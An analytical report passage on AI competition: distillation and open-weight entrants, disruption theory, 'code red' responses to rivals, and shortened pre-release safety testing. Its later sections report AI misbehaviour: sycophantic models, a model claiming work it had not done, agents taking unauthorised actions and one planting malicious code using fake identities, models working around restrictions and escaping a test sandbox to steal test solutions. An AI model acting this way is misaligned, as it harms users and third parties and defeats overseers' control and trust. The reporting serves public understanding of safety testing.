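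Whether the leaders have overshot what customers need also depends on the work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, all 13 models in Amazon's table score between 78.7 and 90.8, and Kimi beats Fable by almost five points. A customer whose work resembles that test gains little from an expensive model, unless the test is too easy to tell the models apart. A customer with very long jobs still needs an expensive model. Kimi has passed the previous generation of closed models on such jobs, but Claude's Opus line went from 5.7 to 60.1 in one generation, so the leaders are improving faster than the newcomers.

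Ergo is harder to classify. Christensen's typical disrupter is a smaller company with fewer resources, which Amazon is not. Ergo is also aimed at coding and business agents, where Anthropic earns most of its money. Still, it is cheaper and worse than the best Claude models, and its price advantage is largest in routine work that is easy to check, which is where a low-end entrant would start. Christensen also came to treat disruption as relative to a company's business. Catalogue retailers could use the internet to do more of what they already did, while shops could not. Similarly, Ergo helps Amazon's cloud business sell more computing, but a free model of similar quality would hurt a company that depends on selling access to its own models.

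### Open weights as a strategy

Giving a model away makes sense for a company that earns its money from related services. Fried (2026) points out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can charge for running its model Ergo. Because Amazon designs its chips and models together, it can also make its own cloud an attractive place to run Ergo, though customers remain free to go elsewhere. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted US organisation, since many of the leading ones are Chinese.

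Anthropic and OpenAI could respond to an open-weight entrant by lowering their prices or selling a smaller model. Publishing the weights of their best models would hurt their business much more, because any cloud company could then run those models and charge less. Christensen looked for this kind of asymmetry, where incumbents have strong reasons not to copy an entrant, and here open weights contribute more to it than the difference in quality does.

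More companies are also entering the low end of the market, as he described. Fried lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection alongside Amazon's. If the theory holds, competition among these companies will shrink their margins, and the survivors will move into harder work. Wood called Ergo the first model from a new "production line", so Amazon, at least, plans to keep moving up. Fried reports that such models are helping some businesses cut their bills, but this falls far short of showing that customers are leaving the leaders in large numbers.

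### How entrants catch up

Newcomers can improve quickly partly because they can learn from published papers which of many plausible methods works, without repeating the leaders' failed experiments. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 by rewarding answers that a program could check, and other developers could use the method within weeks.

Training is also becoming more compute-efficient. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters (5%) for each token. *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026) reports Amazon's estimate that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Base on code and 5.9 times on documents. But Kimi K2 dates from mid-2025, and Moonshot has presumably learnt to train more efficiently since then too.

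Headline costs also need careful reading. The $5.6 million widely quoted for DeepSeek is the estimated cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so a company starting from nothing would have had to spend more.

Open weights let a newcomer skip pretraining, the most expensive stage, by adapting a model that someone else has pretrained. Newcomers often do this by distillation, training their model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large set of questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the good ones. In the classic version, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains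 more information than the token it picked. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, and often only a summary of the reasoning, so distillers try to get the model to output its full reasoning.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one distillation project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times. But distillation can't reproduce everything the original model can do, and it still requires computing power. The Shanghai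 researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), reports billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a US developer blocked one. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5. They called distillation the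 core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

They also advised US developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. Honest customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

Part of the advisory seems inconsistent with its own dates. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several of them came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the middle of the year. These later models may have helped train DeepSeek's updated versions of R1 and V3, but they could not have contributed to the original R1, which surprised many people in January. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to it.

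China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. Its spokesperson said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that US companies use too, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). A US official told Reuters that in private talks that month, Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, without promising anything specific. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output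 to build competitors.

The US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's own disclosures measure how much distillation contributed.

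DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, so distillation on the scale alleged did not replace pretraining. It could still have mattered a great deal in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model works through a problem. Measuring its effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, and only the accused companies can do that. For now, it seems safer to treat distillation as one factor among several.

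### "We have no moat"

Some at Google were already worried that outsiders would catch up in May 2023, when an engineer's memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is whatever stops rivals from taking a company's customers. The weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were adapting them for a few hundred dollars or less. The engineer thought that these open models would soon match Google's, that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable, and that very large models were slowing Google down.

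The forecast's technical predictions have been fairly accurate. Open models have stayed only months behind closed ones, and Kimi now beats the previous generation of closed models on most of Amazon's tests. The commercial predictions have done badly so far, since customers still pay Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars every quarter even though many free models are available. The engineer was also wrong about who the challengers would be. The strongest open models come from companies that can train networks with a trillion parameters, and hobbyists mostly adapt what those companies release.

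But he predicted that people would stop paying once free models were comparable to paid ones, and they still aren't for the hardest work. Revenue from routine work, where free models are nearly comparable, would test his argument better than total revenue.

### How well the theory predicts

Christensen's critics complain that he picked cases that suited him. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 examples from his first two books on disruptive innovation by asking experts on each industry whether four parts of the theory were present (*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015).

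| Part of the theory | Cases where the experts found it |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 |
| They overshot what customers needed | 17 of 77 |
| They were able to respond | 47 of 77 |
| They floundered because of the newcomer | 48 of 77 |
| All four together | 7 of 77 |

If the theory's four parts were unrelated, about four or five cases would show all of them by chance, which is not far below the seven that did. Overshoot is the least supported part, which makes the theory harder to apply to AI, where customers tend to find uses for extra ability. Many of the companies in the sample had other troubles, such as old pension obligations or changing economies of scale. In a follow-up, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King (2017) accepted that disruption happens but called it rare, and warned newcomers that established companies will seldom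 ignore them.

Several people thought the review was too harsh. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) called its reading of the theory "very literal", and two of the three replies introduced in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* disputed its conclusions. This criticism has some merit, because a manager might get a useful warning from a case with only three of the theory's four parts.

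Christensen replied that people misuse the word "disruption", that disruption is a process that can take decades, and that a disruptive path doesn't guarantee success. He and his colleagues also report that predictions published in 2004 matched later events in four of six industries, but coin tosses would match at least four about a third of the time. In a better test, researchers who did not know the outcomes used the theory's rules to sort 48 ventures that Intel had started, and the sorting predicted survival better than chance. Business students also got better at picking survivors after a short lesson in the theory. Christensen and his colleagues admit that the samples were small and that survival is a crude stand-in for leading a market. Only about 10% of the ventures survived, so predicting that every one would fail would have been right about 90% of the time.

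Christensen wrongly expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace larger ones and ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging. He also doubted the iPhone, then later decided that it was disruptive to laptops rather than to other phones. That may be true, but a theory is hard to test if its user can decide afterwards which product was disrupted. An analyst who calls Ergo disruptive should therefore write down now whose customers it will take, for which work, and by when.

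With that discipline, analysts can use the checklist to predict something about the order of events. If Ergo or Kimi is disruptive, Anthropic should lose cheap, routine, easily checked jobs first and long, difficult ones last. If customers of every kind switch at the same time when somebody releases a better model, that is ordinary competition. The theory doesn't give a usable probability that either newcomer will succeed, and King and Baatartogtokh's advice to treat it as "a warning rather than a prediction" seems about right.

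## What companies do after a rival's breakthrough

Christensen expected companies to fight back at once when a competitor goes after their best customers, and AI developers have done so several times since 2022. Typically, managers see a rival's product, declare an internal emergency and move people onto the threatened business within days. Both Google and OpenAI have called such an emergency a "code red". In a code red, executives tell staff to drop less important work and concentrate on a single goal.

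The alarm can change who works on what, which projects get computing power, when a product comes out and how much risk managers will accept. It can't produce a new frontier model in a few weeks, as the time between a rival's release and the apparent response suggests:

| Rival's release | What the company released next | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google's Bard, 21 March 2023 | 111 |
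| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 |

Google could build a product around an existing language model in 111 days, but OpenAI could do little more in 11 or 23 days than choose when to release a model that was finished or nearly finished. Any effect on safety in the two OpenAI cases would therefore have to come from the last few weeks of work before release.

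### Google's code red and Bard

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could have rivalled ChatGPT. The company had been slow to release such systems, partly because they invent facts and can produce offensive text, and partly because they threatened its search advertising. Grant and Metz reported the code red in the New York Times in December 2022. Citing a memo and a recording, they wrote that Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. Trust and Safety normally deals with harmful uses of Google's products. Some of its staff may have done similar work on the new products, but Grant and Metz don't say so.

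Google also sped up its approvals of AI projects. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology to fast-track them, though some replied that they would maintain safety standards. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today, bases this account on 15 current and former employees of the two companies and on internal documents. In a presentation, Google described a "Green Lane" for quicker ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called this disappointing and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful.

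Google loosened at least one of its standards for releasing products, which it scores on several measures of readiness. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group that checked products against the company's AI principles, told the group that a product might launch with a score of 80 or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Child safety still required 100%. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports this and also describes an internal trial of Bard. One employee found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February 2023 nearly 7,000 people viewed another employee's message asking Google not to launch Bard.

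In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She disputed this, saying that she had added risks to the document and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether the launch should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had chosen the word "experiment" hoping that the public would forgive Bard's faults.

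Of the cases here, this one has the clearest evidence that a rival's product weakened a safety check. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, and that it still had many issues. But ChatGPT didn't cause all of Google's problems. Ethics reviews were voluntary for most products, and Google's ethics researchers had been in conflict with management since 2020. Some employees thought that Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Neither investigation describes anyone coming to harm by following Bard's advice.

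### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft was the challenger in early 2023, so it acted more because it saw an opportunity than because it was alarmed. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI. Microsoft (2023) announced a chatbot inside its Bing search engine on 7 February, six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public. The company started with a limited preview and a waiting list, but planned to reach millions of people within weeks. It also said that it and OpenAI had built in safeguards against harmful content.

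Within days, users found that the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for them. Microsoft found that this tended to happen in chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to copy the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five messages per session and 50 per day, as The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported.

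Microsoft argued that it needed the public's help to find such faults. Its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, says that improving the product "can’t be done solely in the lab". TweakTown quotes the company as saying that internal testing would not typically turn up such long conversations. This argument is only partly convincing. By Microsoft's figures, about 1% of users had chats of more than 50 messages, so a private trial with 1,000 ordinary users would have included about ten of them. A paid tester could also have typed 15 questions in well under an hour.

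Microsoft may have had a warning. On 23 November 2022, almost 11 weeks before the new Bing launched, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, whose replies included "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that the company had been testing the feature in India since late 2020. If the complaint was accurate, Microsoft had evidence of the problem and failed to act on it. A longer test would have helped only if someone had passed such reports to the people deciding on the launch.

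The dates also make it less clear that rivalry destroyed Microsoft's ethics work. Employees warned about a planned chatbot in spring 2022, and Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups that October, a month before ChatGPT came out. It laid off the remaining members in mid-March 2023, after Bing's launch, though Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that worrying about things the company could fix later was an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to launch a new kind of product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. But he sent the email in March, so it is better evidence of the mood after the launch than of the reasons for it.

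### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

Altman announced OpenAI's response to DeepSeek himself. After DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests at a much lower price, he called R1 impressive and wrote, "We will pull up some releases," meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. The post, quoted by BGR, did not name the releases. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a new reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, and deep research, an agent for long research tasks, a few days later.

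However, o3-mini was already close to release when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* reports that on 17 January Altman thanked outside safety researchers for testing o3-mini, said that OpenAI had finalised a version and promised to release it in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. R1 therefore did not noticeably change the date, and it can hardly have shortened the outside testing that Altman had already thanked researchers for. Someone who knew only the two release dates would probably have concluded that R1 had hurried the release.

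Deep research is a better candidate for an accelerated release. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives the dates of its wider rollout, which reached all subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 February, but we can't tell from these dates what OpenAI had originally planned. Altman's post is good evidence that OpenAI intended to bring something forward, but it doesn't show which tests, if any, the company gave up.

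DeepSeek also affected OpenAI's thinking about open weights. On the day o3-mini came out, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Publishing weights may matter more for safety than moving a release date by a week or two, because a developer can't recall them.

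### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

By late 2025 Google was gaining on OpenAI. Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, the preference leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while visits to ChatGPT's website slipped to 5.84 billion in November. But ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the same article, so OpenAI was losing ground more slowly than the term "code red" might suggest.

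On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The Associated Press (2025) reported that he put off several other projects, including advertising, the Pulse assistant, and agents meant to help users with shopping or their health. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. According to PPC Land, he encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up daily calls for the people responsible for ChatGPT. The published accounts of what he postponed do not mention any safety work.

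GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December and a new image model on 16 December. In an account quoted by Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, people familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Verge that the company had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 from later in the month to 9 December because of its competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date. She also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so a version existed before the memo. These accounts conflict on the reason for the release date, but a company can work on a model for many months and still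 release it a week or two early.

None of these reports shows that OpenAI shortened safety testing. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) comes closest. It reproduces a Wall Street Journal story reporting that executives overruled some employees who had asked for a later release so that the company could make the model better. "Better" might mean safer, but it might equally mean faster or more accurate. Simo said that OpenAI only releases models when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols, but this is the company's own assurance. Settling the question would require the testing schedule from before the memo and a record of what testers did.

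OpenAI delayed at least one launch for a safety reason during the same weeks. It had promised a December launch for ChatGPT's "adult mode" but postponed it until early 2026 because it was still working on how to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults.

### What the memo told staff to improve

The kind of improvement the memo asked for relates more clearly to safety. Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. User signals include the choices people make when ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. OpenAI collects millions of these choices a day and can train a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer.

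OpenAI had relied heavily on user signals to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024. Versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they were very popular with people on LM Arena. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose sharply. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In spring 2025, OpenAI had to address a model that flattered its users, some of whom became delusional or manic during long conversations. Families later sued the company. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such illness, and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

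OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. The company may therefore have been able to use this feedback more safely in December than before. Still, the memo made a leaderboard position an explicit goal only months after a similar approach had gone wrong. A company can run every planned safety test and still end up with a riskier product if it responds to a rival by training for something its tests measure poorly.

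### How much a code red reveals

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds several times before, and that its leaders do this when they want staff to focus on one subject (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Earlier ones dealt with DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said many businesses declare code reds from time to time, and found the alarm "quite refreshing" for a company with so many projects (Nolan, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*, 2025).

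Both executives had an interest in sounding calm, but their description fits the record. In spring 2025, OpenAI declared a lesser alarm, a "code orange", over ChatGPT's flattery and put more people on the problem. In October it declared another code orange to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Such alarms can therefore move staff towards safety work or away from it.

A code red does not necessarily work, either. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz did not expect the new model to solve the problems that had prompted the code red. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and Altman admitted that his company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining. OpenAI began winding down Sora and other side projects, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), and the eight-week pause became a lasting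 change of strategy.

### Why companies find it hard to wait

Investors can punish a poor response to a rival within hours. Google lost $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, made a factual error in its first presentation, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nervous managers could take such a loss as a reason to improve the product quickly or to check it more carefully.

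OpenAI was still a private company in December 2025, but it depended on investors even more. It had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, about 140 times the nearly $10 billion it expected from ChatGPT that year, and was counting on raising another $100 billion. Such a company needs people to believe that it will keep growing, and a rival at the top of the rankings weakens that belief even before taking many customers. Altman has said that "you just don’t let any competitor get oxygen".

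The stock listings of 2026 may have added to the pressure. In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions and had to keep offering better models to justify them. Anthropic has since sold its shares. Her account of the incentive is reasonable, but she does not identify a release that either company brought forward because of a listing. She also notes that companies may face legal liability if their products prove unsafe, so haste could also hurt shareholders.

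Developers also compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom want to work on the best models. By December 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Such departures can slow work on the next model, which makes further departures more likely. A quick, visible success may persuade researchers to stay, so a developer may have reason to hurry even if customers would wait another month.

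Computing capacity costs money whether or not a company uses it. Anthropic's contract with xAI costs $1.25 billion a month, which is about $41 million a day, or $575 million over a two-week delay. The company can still use the chips during a delay to serve its existing models or train the next one, so not all of that money is wasted. The delay costs the company the extra revenue that the new model would have earned in those two weeks, minus whatever the chips earn in the meantime. That cost is small if customers are content with the old model but much larger if they are leaving for a rival's, so a rival's breakthrough can make the same two weeks of testing look more expensive.

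Pressure from governments can slow a wide release. According to The Information, Altman told staff in June 2026 that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.

### The case for reacting to rivals

Most of this also has an innocent explanation. Companies in every market copy good ideas and fix weak products when a competitor embarrasses them, and customers benefit. Before Google's code red, its engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models, and some experimented with other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw positive changes from OpenAI's challenge. Three years after the code red, Google had a model good enough to alarm OpenAI. Companies can speed up in such cases by putting off other work, as when OpenAI's advertising team could wait eight weeks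 without making ChatGPT any less safe.

This explanation fits the available evidence on o3-mini and much of what OpenAI did in December 2025. It fits Bard less well, because Google lowered a standard and released the product against its reviewers' advice.

Markets are also better at correcting faults that customers notice. When Bing's chatbot insulted users, they published the conversations, and Microsoft limited the length of chats within ten days. Customers can't see when a developer has skipped a test for a rare or hidden danger, so competitors that ran the test gain little from it.

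## What has happened to safety testing before release

Most of what outsiders know about shortened safety tests comes from people who ran them, either employees who spoke anonymously or members of outside groups that developers let test their models before release. The companies have replied to these accounts and, in 2026, published some unusually frank ones of their own. More of this material is about OpenAI than any other developer, so readers can conclude much less about its rivals.

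### From six months to days

In spring 2024, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o. This was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its rules on testing for catastrophic dangers, but its leaders had already set a launch date in May. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The account relies on three anonymous sources familiar with the matter. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

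A representative of the testing team disagreed, saying that a week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version OpenAI released without changing the release date. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the story claims that a longer test would have found something serious.

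OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers were getting less. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI employees and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but by 2025 they had only days with new models, and less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released that April. One person testing o3 called this "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

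METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, publicly made a similar complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time", with only simple software around the models, and expected that more effort would have raised the scores. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that even staff could not tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it. Anonymous insiders may therefore have seen only part of the testing.

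Testers were very likely short of time in both years, since staff, an outside tester and OpenAI's own representative all describe tight schedules. The fall from six months to days is harder to interpret because the six-month figure comes from a single model, GPT-4. OpenAI spent much of that time on the model's post-training, so testers could keep working without causing a delay.

### Late and missing system cards

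Developers can also save time on disclosure. Three of them have put products on the market before publishing a system card, or without publishing one at all:

| Product | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None, as OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
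| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August, six weeks later |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | After release |

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists both OpenAI releases among the moves that worried safety experts that spring. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, calling it experimental, much as it had called Bard an experiment two years earlier. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought the missing card broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

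A company that publishes no model card may still have tested its model. After *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) drew attention to the missing documentation, people argued over whether xAI had run safety tests at all. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that Google and OpenAI at least assessed safety before release and documented their findings, while xAI did not. Marks works for a competitor, so he has both the knowledge to judge xAI and a reason to be hard on it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was false that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) later described how the company evaluates behaviour and builds safeguards, but it is dated six weeks after the release, so it can't by itself show which tests xAI ran before then.

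xAI did the same thing a year later. Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted that Grok 4.5 had no card at launch. OpenAI's card for its competing model GPT-5.6 listed faults such as claiming to have done work it had not done, according to Forkast. The Grok card that eventually appeared from SpaceXAI, xAI's new trading name, gives its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities.

### What a short test misses

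Some abilities take a long time to find. GPT-4's testers discovered concerning capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test would probably have missed them. Testing is slow partly because evaluators have to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. An agent may fail a task because a tool broke or because it misread the required format, and the tester must then fix the setup and try again. After about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, METR was still seeing many such failures. METR reported that the model had not outperformed the best public one, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. The tests had therefore shown some of what o1-preview could do but not the most it could do, which matters more for a release decision.

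Evaluators also need time to repeat tests, because a few runs can miss rare behaviour. In summer 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. If 10 in 122 runs go wrong, an evaluator with time for only ten runs has a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. One agent went much further than most and tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, using invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. If that happens once in 122 runs on average, an evaluator who stops after 30 has a 78% chance of missing it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off safeguards, so these rates do not apply to ordinary customers.

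Test runs are getting longer because developers now train models to work alone for days or weeks. An evaluator can repeat a two-day task only three times in a week, unless they pay for enough computing power to run many copies at once.

Fixing a fault takes longer than finding it, because developers must also test the fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using an unreleased model saw it work around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI cut off access and turned the failures into new tests. It then retrained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that examines a whole session rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored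 limited staff access only after this check. A team with a week before launch might find and patch such a fault but would have little time to learn whether the patch worked.

### Outside evaluators

By July 2026, outside testers were describing a shortage of time and access across the industry. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now got days with a model instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap that they reach before they can run a large test.

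Money is also short. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that each such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and more testing time does not solve that problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing windows are short and access is limited because developers admit evaluators voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

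Developers can give evaluators more time by letting them start on early snapshots of a model. OpenAI has done this with outside groups, and has let some of them read the model's reasoning. One of the complaints in *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short summary of the Financial Times story, is that tests were run on earlier versions instead of final models.

Evaluators can also lose access for reasons other than haste. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving AISI access, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that US companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic might instead have wanted to save time or been wary after AISI's findings on Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. It gave no reason but said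 it was working to widen access.

### Harm during testing

Testing before release protects the public only if the testing itself is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had left off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of the isolated test environment and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, so the harm came before any decision about release.

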